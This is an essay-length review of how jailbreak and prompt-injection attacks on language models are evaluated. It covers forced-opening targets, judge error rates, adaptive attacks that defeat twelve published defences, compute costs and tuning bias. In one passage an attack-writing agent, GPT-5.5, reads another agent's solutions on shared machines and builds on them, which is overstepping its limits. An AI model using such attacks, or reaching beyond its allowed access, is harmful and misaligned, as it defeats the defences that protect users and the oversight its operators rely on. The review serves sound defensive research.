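| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 9.5% | 51.0% |

Llama-2 looks like the most vulnerable of the four models with the stock opening and the least vulnerable with the chosen openings. Its ten-point lead in the first column could be due to chance, because there were so few requests. Its low rate in the second column is more convincing, because with the chosen openings it also had the lowest rate when the attack could add only 20 tokens, at 24% compared with 42% to 55% for the others. This large difference did not appear with the stock opening and 20 tokens, where all four models were between 11% and 17%.

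The second column seems the fairer comparison, even though each model had a different target, because the success criterion was the same throughout and the openings were only a means of meeting it. The judge that scored the answers had also helped to choose the openings, which could favour openings that exploit its mistakes. However, the chosen openings also did better according to three other judges.

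Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, went further and dropped the fixed opening as the goal, aiming instead for any response that a judge considers harmful. On the ordinary Llama 3 8B, this raised the ASR from 35% to 73%. They also attacked a version with circuit breakers, a type of training meant to interrupt harmful answers. With the stock opening the ASR was only 2%, which on its own would have made the defence look nearly unbreakable. It rose to 14% with openings chosen by the method of Zhu and colleagues, and to 23% when any harmful answer counted.

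The study's headline claim is an increase from 2% to 50%, but the two figures cover different sets of requests. The 2% is a share of all 200 requests, while the 50% is a share of the subset on which an attack had already succeeded against the ordinary model, and these are presumably easier. No attack of this type in the study succeeded on more than 73% of requests to the ordinary model, so if the attack failed on every request outside that subset, its overall rate would be at most 37%. The change in requests therefore accounts for part of the apparent improvement.

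The new goal also takes more compute per step, because the attack must generate responses and have them judged. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since the new version still did better at most running times when Geisler and colleagues let the stock-opening attack run for ten times as many steps on the ordinary Llama 3 8B. A more serious worry is that the main attack may have learned to fool the judge, because the same judge both guided and scored it. In a second experiment, a different judge guided the attack, and the ASR still rose on all five models, by 5 to 30 points.

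*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) compared six kinds of attacker target for prompt injection on five undefended models. Some cases don't allow every kind of target, so a simple average for each kind would cover a different mix of easy and hard cases. On the 37 cases that allowed all six, the average attack success rate ranged from 9.4% to 21.8% across targets. Attack success rates for two equally good defences could therefore differ by a factor of two if researchers tested them with different targets.

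More freedom in the output doesn't always make an attack easier. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025), under the same defences, standard injections succeeded less often at getting a model to write an advertisement for a company than at getting it to print a fixed web link. This was so even though the advertisement counted as a success if the company's name appeared anywhere in the response.

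### Does a forced opening lead to a harmful answer?

Researchers adopted forced openings because these are much easier to search for than whole answers. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) justified the shortcut on the grounds that a model that begins with harmful text will continue in the same way. That was a reasonable assumption for models at the time, but it has become less reliable.

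Zhu and colleagues tested the link directly by writing the stock opening into the model's response themselves, which is the best result an attack on the opening could achieve, and letting the model continue. The models no longer refused outright, but most of their answers were still incomplete, off the subject or deliberately absurd, and the success rate was not much higher than for the ordinary attack. In the ordinary attack with 20 added tokens, Llama-2 refused outright 72% of the time. Gemma-2 refused only 4% of the time, but 85% of its responses were incomplete or unrealistic. A test that checked only the opening would have made Gemma-2 look far weaker than Llama-2, although both resisted almost 90% of the attacks.

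This also affects comparisons between attacks. An attack that can use 40 tokens is generally better at forcing an opening than one that can use 20. On Gemma-2, the longer text did not raise the ASR when the target was the stock opening (11.2% with 20 tokens and 9.5% with 40), but raised it from 42% to 51% when the target was an opening chosen for the model. A better search algorithm could therefore appear to be no improvement in a test with a poor target.

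*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) tested added texts of different lengths on Gemma-7B. The longest, at 60 tokens, had the lowest attack success rate, although some shorter ones gave a lower probability to the first token the attack was trying to force. Very long texts often led the model to answer an unrelated request.

More recent work shows that the right opening can be very effective. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) supplied openings to recent open models and found near-perfect success rates for most of them. But it counted an attack on a request as successful if any of several kinds of opening worked, which is an easier test to pass than success with one stock opening. The result is therefore compatible with the failures that Zhu and colleagues saw. Differences between models and judges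 may also contribute to the gap between the two results.

The text an attack adds can also do more than produce the opening. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that many texts found by a search for ways to force an opening on Gemma-2 still raised the success rate when the researchers supplied the opening themselves. Most of these texts worked on more than 2% of other harmful requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. All of them came from a search for the same kind of opening, so success at forcing it is weak evidence of how useful a text will be to an attacker.

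The link is much closer when the forced text is itself what the attacker wants. In *Claudini*, the benign verdict from OpenAI's safeguard model was both the target of the search and the measure of success. The study reports each method's average loss, defined as minus the logarithm of the probability of the target text. The last column converts that loss back into a probability.

| Attack on the safeguard | ASR | Average loss | Equivalent probability |
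|---|---|---|---|
| Best method from the second run | 80% | 0.23 | 79% |
| Best method from the first run | 75% | 0.37 | 69% |
| Best older method | 48% | 0.91 | 40% |
| Second-best older method listed | 40% | 1.02 | 36% |
| Third-best older method listed | 30% | 1.23 | 29% |

The two measures rank the methods identically and have similar values. The values are similar partly by luck, since the ASR comes from the model's single most probable output. But we would hope to see the same ranking when the search has the right goal, and this agreement is missing from the results for stock openings.

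### When the judge makes different mistakes

So far the success criterion has meant what really counts as a success. In practice, researchers see only the judge's verdicts. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the two, for tests with one response per goal:

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Here α is the true probability of success and E(ASR) is the average ASR that the judge would report. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge accepts. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it accepts.

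The formula shows where the 46% and 60% in their earlier example of two equally vulnerable systems come from (α is 0.5 for both):

system A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%

system B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60%

If both systems were perfectly safe, α would be zero and the ASRs would equal the false positive rates, 16% and 30%.

If researchers know the error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

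α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 50%, for both systems. The error rates have to come from responses labelled by people, separately for each system and preferably for each attack. The correction also magnifies errors. With these figures, an error of three percentage points in the ASR becomes one of five points in α.

Unequal errors of this size do occur. Zhu and colleagues labelled 800 responses by hand and found that existing judges reported an ASR of nearly 40% on Gemma-2 when the true rate was about 10%. The formula implies a false positive rate of at least about a third. The judges never scored a direct refusal as a success, but they often scored incomplete or absurd answers as successes. Models that refuse outright, as Llama-2 usually did, therefore get a more accurate score than models that start to comply and then give nothing useful.

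Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* for two of Anthropic's models. With a rule-based judge, the ASR was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT-based judge, it was 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. At least one judge must have been badly wrong about at least one model.

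Error rates can differ between attacks in the same way. Adding gibberish to a request may cause a model to produce nonsense that a judge mistakes for harmful help, which would inflate the scores of attacks that use gibberish relative to those that use ordinary language.

### What artificial targets can show

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, recommend that much research test for a fixed text instead of a full harmful answer. A test for harmful answers needs a set of requests, a target for the search and a judge, and each can introduce errors that nobody has measured. A program can check for a fixed text almost without error. Schwinn and colleagues also believe that current attacks are weak mainly because their search algorithms are weak, and that researchers can improve the algorithms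 without first agreeing on what counts as harm.

Another advantage of artificial targets is that researchers can choose ones they know to be achievable. A failed jailbreak could mean that the model is robust or that the attack is poor. To separate these explanations, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* first used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, an early language model, produce a rare output. It then ran existing attacks on the same cases. The best attack solved only 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Since every case had a solution, every failure was due to a weakness in the attack. Schwinn and colleagues propose a similar test in which a model reveals a secret key only if it receives a particular hidden input.

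The random targets in *Claudini* serve the same purpose. *Claudini* drew ten tokens at random so that an attack couldn't benefit from the meaning of the text or from the model having memorised it. The method that did best against SecAlign came from this task, so at least some of its search ability carried over to a different task and a defended model. This is good evidence for using random targets to develop and compare search algorithms.

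Results from forcing a model to output random tokens are much less useful for judging a defence. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and a request for random tokens isn't harmful, so a carefully trained model could be as easy to force as one with no safety training.

A high rate on random targets could even reflect a strength of the model. The attacks in *Claudini* could add 15 tokens to force a target of ten, which is enough for a plain instruction to repeat the target, although only the agent using GPT-5.5 found this solution. A model that copies text accurately would then look more vulnerable than one that can't. Cooper and colleagues describe the same problem in research on memorisation. A model asked to repeat passages from its training data will usually do so, but it repeats unfamiliar passages just as well, so the result isn't evidence of memorisation.

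Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simple tests can create a false sense of security. In one of their examples, rewriting a harmful request in the past tense jailbroke most leading models. People discovered this weakness, which automated attacks had missed. A defence could therefore do very well against forced random strings and still fail when an attacker rewords a harmful request.

Cooper and colleagues recommend matched comparisons for memorisation research, and these would help here too. Researchers could force the same text on the same model with and without the defence. If both rates were 100%, the defence made no visible difference at that budget, but if the defended model's rate were lower, the gap would measure its protection against that kind of forcing. *Heads of Security* makes this type of comparison with ordinary injections, reporting 5% for SecAlign and 16% for the undefended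 Llama model on the same 100 cases.

The undefended model also has to be able to do the task. *DefenseComposer* (2026) tried to compare the 8-billion-parameter SecAlign with the model it was built from, on tasks that require tools. The attack success rate was 0% for both. But the undefended model completed only 2 of 40 tasks when nobody was attacking it, often because it couldn't produce a valid tool call. It would therefore have failed to carry out most of the attacker's instructions even if it had tried to follow them.

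## The view that only the strongest tailored attack counts

Equal budgets and a common definition of success make a comparison fairer, but each test still covers only the attacks that somebody ran. Real attackers can use any attack they like. Many security researchers therefore hold that a defence should be judged by how it does against the strongest attack anyone can build for it. On this view, a fair comparison would use an attack tailored to each defence and set no artificial limit on effort.

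### A measured rate is a lower bound

Suppose a test has fixed rules about the goals, what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. Let V be the share of goals that the best possible attack would achieve under those rules. No actual attack can achieve more, so

measured ASR ≤ V.

The measured ASR is a lower bound on the defence's vulnerability. A high ASR shows that the defence is weak, provided the judge is right, and no later test can change that. A low ASR can mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, warn that such a bound can be arbitrarily far from the true value. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, while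 a defender has to show that no attack works.

A measured attack success rate (ASR) is only a lower bound on what the strongest attack would achieve, so two measured ASRs can't establish which of two defences is stronger. Suppose researchers measure an ASR of 10% on defence A and 40% on defence B, so A looks much better. Someone then builds stronger attacks, which succeed on 90% of goals against A and 45% against B. All four measurements can be correct, because the strongest attack's success rate against A was at least 90% from the start. The new figures don't settle the ranking either, since the next attack on B might reach 95%.

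Showing that one defence is more robust than another requires an upper bound on its vulnerability that is below the lower bound on the other's. For small image classifiers, a mathematical proof can sometimes provide the upper bound. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested nine models that recognise handwritten digits. One came with a proof that it would classify at least 93.32% of the test images correctly under any attack within the rules. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its accuracy under the strongest possible attack is between those two figures. None of the other eight models kept more than 92.83%. The model with the proof is therefore the most robust of the nine under those rules, whatever attacks people invent later.

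Nobody can yet prove how well a large language model would withstand the strongest possible attack. Schwinn and colleagues explain that most such proofs never scaled even to large image datasets, and that the size of language models and the complexity of language make the problem worse. Researchers have to rely on lower bounds on a model's vulnerability, which they can improve only by using stronger attacks.

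### What happened with image classifiers

The case for tailored attacks comes largely from a decade of research on image classifiers, in which an attacker makes small changes to an image so that the model mislabels it. These studies usually report accuracy under attack, the share of images the model still labels correctly, so a stronger attack lowers this accuracy.

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained a classifier to give similar scores to an image and its attacked version. They reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their version of adversarial training, the standard method of training on attacked images, reached 3.9%. Their attacks ran for at most ten steps.

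Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started from the evaluation code that the defence's developers had released. Accuracy fell significantly when they raised the number of attack steps from the default 20 to 100. Their own version of the same standard attack, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6%. The developers accepted this result but said that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. The drop from the published 27.9% to 0.6% may therefore be partly due to the difference in models.

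Mosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by running weak and strong attacks on the same models. The table shows accuracy under attack on a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Attack | Logit pairing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps from one starting point | 31.8% | 25.5% |
| 400 steps from one starting point | 10.0% | 19.5% |
| 400 steps from each of 100 starting points | 3.6% | 16.3% |

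The longer attacks also took larger steps. Logit pairing is ahead in the first row and well behind in the other two, so the reversal in the invented example above also occurs in real results.

More computing doesn't always fix a weak test. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven made the model's gradients useless to an attacker. Attacks that followed the gradients missed images that could still fool the model. The researchers designed attacks around this problem, which completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other. One defence, combined with adversarial training, had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. Their attack cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone.

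Developers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all 13 defences they examined, although the developers had already tested nearly all of them this way. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the developers' own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a person has to tune the attack to each defence and that no automatic procedure is enough.

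Using a fixed set of four attacks with the same settings on every defence, Croce and Hein nevertheless measured lower accuracy than the published figure for 48 of 49 models. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. Of the 25 models in their largest group, the two with the highest published accuracies (68.7% and 66.9%) fell to 17th and 22nd. Their computing budget was similar to the average in the original tests, so better attacks must account for much of the change.

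Even this standard set of attacks gave only a lower bound on how many images could fool a model. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that searches for a suitable attack on each defence. On 10 of the models tested, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more images that fooled the model than Croce and Hein's set did. Adversarial training has held up best over the years, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to large models and that its protection against one kind of attack doesn't carry over to another.

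### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of language models have repeated many of the early mistakes. Developers often try their defences only on a fixed list of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack with a small budget. The researchers attacked 12 published defences, using whichever of their methods seemed most likely to work against each. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded about 90% of the time or more against ten of the 12.

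Eight of the defences guard against prompt injection in models that use tools such as email and calendars. Nasr and colleagues compared a standard injection template against these defences with an automated search, in which a language model proposes attacks and gets feedback on their results. The table covers Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without seven of the defences, as well as the 70-billion-parameter SecAlign and the Llama model it is based on.

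| Model and defence | ASR, fixed template | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini with Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini with Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Gemini with PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Gemini with Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Gemini with Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Gemini with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
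| Gemini with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the model a second time on a different task and compares its actions in the two runs. The other four defences in the Gemini rows are filters that look for injections. SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on the same set of tasks.

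For the remaining four defences, Nasr and colleagues mainly trained an attacker model by trial and error. It succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, which adds a protective prompt, and on 100% against circuit breakers. It also succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ, an earlier defence related to SecAlign. Data Sentinel checks for injections by testing whether a model can still repeat a secret key. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no injections, but the attack evaded it every time and made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

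The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The trained attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which people beat every one of the 40 challenges. They don't give a total for computing or labour, and the query counts exclude the work of the attacker model, Gemini 2.5 Pro at its highest reasoning setting.

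In one case, against MELON on the Llama model, the search reached a 76% success rate without information about how the defence worked and 95% with full information. A test that withholds this information could make such a defence look considerably stronger than it would be once its design became public.

The results for GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, show that a fixed attack can make a model look safer than it is. The template never succeeded on it, even with no defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, which complicates the study's conclusion that prompt-based defences add nothing to the undefended model. The researchers expect that a larger budget would raise the success rates on this model, and they saw high variation between runs, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is real protection.

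A defence that achieves a low attack success rate can also make the model less useful to ordinary users. PIGuard did best of the Gemini defences, but the model completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence. Some of PIGuard's apparent strength may come from blocking too much.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their success rates aren't necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each developer's own test procedure. They tested whether the defences worked and found that most didn't. They did not try to measure how hard each one was to break.

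### Why language models are harder to test than image classifiers

For image classifiers, standard attacks became reliable enough to expose most weak defences. Language models are harder to evaluate, partly because judges of harmful answers make mistakes, whereas a wrong image label is easy to recognise. If those mistakes push the measured success rate above the true one, the measured rate is no longer a lower bound. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successes by hand. In one experiment, their attacker model had learned to get high scores in a way that revealed nothing about the defence.

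The search is also harder for text than for images. An image attacker can follow the gradient and adjust each pixel slightly, but a text attacker can change only whole tokens, and replacing one can change the response unpredictably. In early 2025, Schwinn and colleagues wrote that automated attacks usually had success rates well below 100%, even on undefended language models. The adaptive search has since reached 100% on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3 70B, but not on GPT-5 Mini.

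Schwinn and colleagues point out that researchers also lack a simple way to check their attacks on language models for mistakes, because even attacks without limits have needed considerable manual work to succeed. With images, an attacker who can make unlimited changes can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so an attack that still fails must contain a mistake.

People still matter more in attacks on language models than they did in attacks on image models, where a simple program usually beat any human. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and for every scenario, at least one participant succeeded. But this compares one run of the search with hundreds of people. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

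All this makes independent testing expensive. Schwinn and colleagues predicted that outsiders would re-test fewer defences than in image research, where outsiders broke more than 50. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 within the year, but they had staff from three of the largest AI developers and a prize fund. *Claudini* proposes making automated attack development the minimum test for a defence, which would reduce the need for such teams.

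### If everything breaks, what does the test tell us?

Critics of unlimited effort can reply that almost every defence fails such a test, so the test no longer separates good defences from bad ones. For language models, this is close to a mathematical fact, because a model that samples its responses gives nearly every possible text some probability. An attacker with unlimited attempts will therefore eventually get a harmful answer, and V will be 100% for excellent and useless defences alike.

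Image research didn't have this problem because its rules limited how much an attacker could change each pixel. Either some image within the limit fools the model or none does, however long the search takes. More search effort can therefore show more clearly which defences are stronger. Mosbach and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by increasing the search from 40 steps to 200 steps from each of 10,000 starting points, which is 50,000 times as many steps. Accuracy fell from 70.6% to 5.0% for one of the less compute-intensive defences related to logit pairing, but only from 95.2% to 88.0% for adversarial training. The gap between them grew from about 25 percentage points to 83.

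Schwinn and colleagues note that attackers of language models can usually write whatever they like. A length limit, like the 30 tokens in *Claudini*, imposes some restriction, but it is arbitrary for a chatbot that accepts whole documents. Without a limit on what attackers can write, a limit on their effort is the main way left to distinguish one defence from another.

Effort also matters to real attackers, who have limited money, time and skill. Schwinn and colleagues include compute in their description of what an attacker can do, to make it more realistic. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine image defences against black-box attackers of different strengths, to see whether defences that fail against an attacker with full access might still stop a weaker one. Nasr and colleagues themselves accept that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, even though a determined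 attacker can get past them.

### "Can it be broken?" or "at what cost?"

Athalye and colleagues state the opposing position most bluntly. They call it "not meaningful" to restrict an attacker's computation artificially, for example to fewer than several thousand steps. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

The example is convincing because anyone can spend ten seconds on an attack. It would be much less convincing if the two times were ten seconds and ten thousand years. Nasr and colleagues therefore make an exception for defences that, like good ciphers, would take more computing to break than current technology can supply. They do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of chips can break it in 24 hours. This is the same idea as the work factor, with a very high threshold. Eight chips that each performed 4 × 10¹⁴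 useful operations per second would carry out about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in a day, some 900 times the compute budget for each attack on the safeguard model in *Claudini*.

So both sides accept that cost can matter, but they disagree about whether differences below that pass mark are worth measuring. The answer depends on who is using the defence. A bank that lets an AI agent make payments needs to know whether a well-funded thief could hijack it, and raising the thief's cost from $5 to $50 is no help. For a company that gets a lot of low-value spam, the same tenfold increase could make most of the attacks unprofitable.

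Tailored attacks are still needed to measure how much compute it takes to break a defence, because any measured figure is only an upper bound. If one attack breaks a defence with 10¹⁷ FLOPs, the most efficient possible attack needs at most that much and perhaps far less. Athalye and colleagues describe a defence that randomly resizes and pads images. Its developers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but a suitable attack proved practical and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Running the same general-purpose attack with the same budget on two defences therefore doesn't show which takes more compute to break. That requires comparing the most efficient known attack on each.

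Human effort is especially hard to measure. In the competition, people's submissions succeeded more often with the Protect AI filter than without it on four of the six models, and on one of them the success rate rose from 12.8% to 32.5%. A filter that blocks suspicious text is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the difference more likely comes from who took part and how hard they tried.

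The number of queries the automated search needed gives a rough measure of the protection these defences add. SecAlign raised the median for a successful attack from 14 queries, on the Llama model it was built from, to 37, and PIGuard raised Gemini's from 13 to 46. The medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the protection, particularly for PIGuard, which stopped the attack in 29% of cases. The defences differ by this measure even where the success rates are all close to 100%. But almost any attacker can make a few dozen queries, so these defences would fail whether they were judged on how much effort an attack takes or on whether one is possible at all.

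## Should the effort of developing an attack count towards its cost?

A count of queries or FLOPs per goal doesn't include the work of developing an attack tailored to a defence. One argument for leaving this work out is that somebody does it once, and every later attacker only has to run the result. But an attack tuned over 100 experiments will probably beat an untuned one even if the two methods are equally good, so ignoring development effort can make a method look better only because it was tuned more.

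Whether development effort should count depends on the question being asked. The running cost shows how easily people can use an attack that is already public. If the attack doesn't exist yet, the development effort matters too, because someone has to decide that the attack is worth creating. To judge which of two methods is better, a researcher needs both to have had similar development effort, however much that was.

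### Spreading the cost over many uses

An attack that costs D to develop and R to run costs (D + nR)/n, or D/n + R, per use, so development makes up most of the total until n reaches D/R. For the safeguard attacks in *Claudini*, the 100 experiments of a development run used only a third of the computing allowed for one held-out request (10¹⁷ FLOPs against 3 × 10¹⁷). An appendix lists 189 versions of the attack for one of the two runs. At 10¹⁵ FLOPs each, they would raise the total to 1.9 × 10¹⁷, which is still less than one use. (The true figure is higher if each version ran several times with different random seeds.)

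These totals leave out the agent, which reads results and writes code between experiments. *Claudini* gives no token count for the safeguard runs, but reports 260 million tokens for a run with GPT-5.5 on another task. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of that model. If it uses 100 billion parameters for each token, the agent's computing comes to

2 × 10¹¹ × 2.6 × 10⁸ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs,

or about 500 times as much as the safeguard experiments. The real number could be much lower, since an agent rereads the same files often and the provider can store part of that computation. The table shows what each value of D does to the average cost per use in FLOPs.

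| Number of uses | Counting only the experiments (D = 10¹⁷) | Counting the agent too (D = 5 × 10¹⁹) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 5.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| 40 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1,000 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 100,000 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |

The development effort, D, cost little money. The GPT-5.5 run took about 19 minutes per experiment, or 32 hours for 100 experiments, on five data-centre chips. Renting the chips at an assumed $2 per hour each would cost about $320, and the agent's subscription adds $100. This total excludes the researchers' own work, such as adapting 33 published attacks and stepping in when an agent misbehaved.

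The number of times an attack can be used depends on how long it keeps working. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to do worse than fresh versions, because providers block jailbreaks that circulate widely. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that providers can't do this for open models, which people run on their own machines. If an attack costs $400 to develop and $1 per run, its total cost per use is $41 if the provider blocks it after ten uses and $1.40 if it works 1,000 times.

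A provider that finds and blocks attacks quickly therefore raises the attacker's cost without making any single attack harder to run. A measure that ignored D would miss this effect. But counting the full D for a public attack would make a defence look hard to break when anyone can copy the attack, which is the look-up table problem again. D should be the development effort the next attacker would need, given what is already public.

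### How much of a new attack's lead comes from tuning?

Unequal tuning is an old problem in machine learning. The 2021 paper *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* gives the example of RoBERTa, a language model that beat the earlier BERT partly because its developers had a bigger tuning budget.

*Claudini* offers an unusually good check on this for attacks because its researchers also tuned many of the older methods. The task was to force random ten-token outputs. The researchers tuned the 25 highest-ranked older methods on the model Qwen2.5-7B, using a standard tuning program for 100 trials each. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had about 100 experiments in all, or 124 if counted by the versions listed in an appendix. By its sixth experiment, it had beaten the best result from the 2,500 tuning trials.

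The next table gives the average loss on held-out targets, where a lower loss means the forced text is more probable. The first column covers all five models in the evaluation. The second leaves out Qwen2.5-7B, which was used to tune the older methods and for much of the agent's work.

| | Five models | Without Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best older method, default settings | 3.23 | 2.79 |
| Best older method after tuning | 2.51 | 2.33 |
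| Best method written by the agent | 1.85 | 2.14 |

Tuning the older methods removes about half of the agent's lead across the five models, and about 70% of it when Qwen2.5-7B is left out. The remaining lead of 0.2 is small compared with the variation between targets, where the standard deviation is often 1 or more. The lead also varies widely between models. On Llama-3-8B, which neither side had practised on, the agent's method scored 0.40 (lower is better) and the best tuned older method scored 2.01. On Llama-2-7B, the agent's method scored 4.17, worse than the 3.41 of an older method with its default settings. So the agent did improve on the tuned older attacks, but not for every model, and a comparison with default settings would have roughly doubled the apparent improvement.

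This affects how to read the study's two main comparisons. The older method that succeeded on 82% of goals against SecAlign had been through the tuning program, so comparing it with the agents' 100% compares tuned attacks. The researchers mention no such tuning for the older methods on OpenAI's safeguard, where the agents' attack led by 80% to 48%. Some of that lead could well disappear if the older methods got 100 trials each. The researchers warn that comparisons with default settings can overstate how new an attack is. They urge anyone proposing a new attack to compare it with attacks that agents have tuned, or to apply the same tuning to their own method.

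The agents also built on earlier research. With the full library of 33 older methods and their results, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a development loss of 0.12. With only one older method and an internet connection, it reached 2.12, even though it found another published method online. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 and 6.03 under the same two conditions. In its restricted run, GPT-5.5 also noticed a Claude agent working on the same machines, looked up its solutions and started building on them, so the researchers restarted the run from before that point. A full estimate of D for these attacks would have to include some share of several years of published research, and nobody has a good way of calculating that share.

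### Comparing results at equal tuning budgets

A researcher who has tried 100 settings can estimate the best result that ten trials would have found. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposes reporting this expected best result for every number of trials up to the number run, and shows how to calculate it from the trials already done.

Suppose four settings of an attack have success rates of 40%, 50%, 50% and 70%. Researchers usually report the 70%. Someone with time to try only one setting should expect the average, 52.5%. With two trials, there are six possible pairs of settings. The better setting scores 50% in three pairs and 70% in the other three, for an average of 60%. If a rival attack had only two trials, it is fair to compare its best result with 60%.

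The 2022 paper *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning* notes that each further trial is less likely to bring an improvement. If trials are independent and drawn from the same range of settings, the chance that the next one beats all k earlier ones is 1/(k + 1), ignoring ties, or 1 in 11 after ten trials and 1 in 101 after a hundred. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten trials is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above. Giving an untuned rival even ten trials would therefore remove more than half of the advantage a method gains from 100.

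The calculation works for random trials but not for an agent that learns from each experiment, because its 50th attempt depends on the previous 49. For an agent, researchers can plot the best result so far against the number of experiments, as *Claudini* does.

Two methods given the same number of trials can take very different amounts of effort to develop. Each trial in the tuning program changes a few settings of a fixed method. An agent can rewrite the whole method, and the researchers set no limit on how many tokens it could use between experiments. The older methods were allowed more than 20 times as many trials as the agent, but the agent did nearly all of the reasoning.

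### The best of many variants looks better than it is

Tuning finds settings that really are better, but it also finds lucky ones. Suppose an agent writes 100 variants of an attack that are all equally good, with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%. Researchers test each variant on the same number of goals and report the best. With 40 goals, a single variant has only a 0.83% chance of succeeding on 28 or more (70%). The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

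1 − (1 − 0.0083)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 57%.

The table gives the average score of the best variant, assuming that the variants' results are independent.

| Equal variants tested | Best score with 40 goals | Best score with 400 goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 54% |
| 100 | 70% | 56% |

None of the variants has a true success rate above 50%, and the winner would fall back to about 50% on a fresh set of goals. In practice the winner's score is usually inflated less than this, because variants of one attack tend to succeed on the same goals.

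For each safeguard run, *Claudini* reports the method with the highest ASR on the 40 held-out requests. In the first run, that method had a slightly worse development loss than an earlier version (1.203 against 1.188), so the researchers seem to have chosen it for its held-out results. Once held-out requests are used to select a method, the method's score on them is no longer an unbiased measurement.

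The study doesn't report how many variants the researchers tested on the 40 requests. If they had tested 100 equal and independent variants with a true ASR of 60%, the best would have scored about 79% on average, almost the reported 80%. This scenario is close to a worst case. The best older method's 48% is probably inflated too, because it was the highest of 33 scores. With 100 new variants and 33 old ones, having more variants to choose from would favour the new attacks by only about three percentage points, far too little to explain the 32-point gap.

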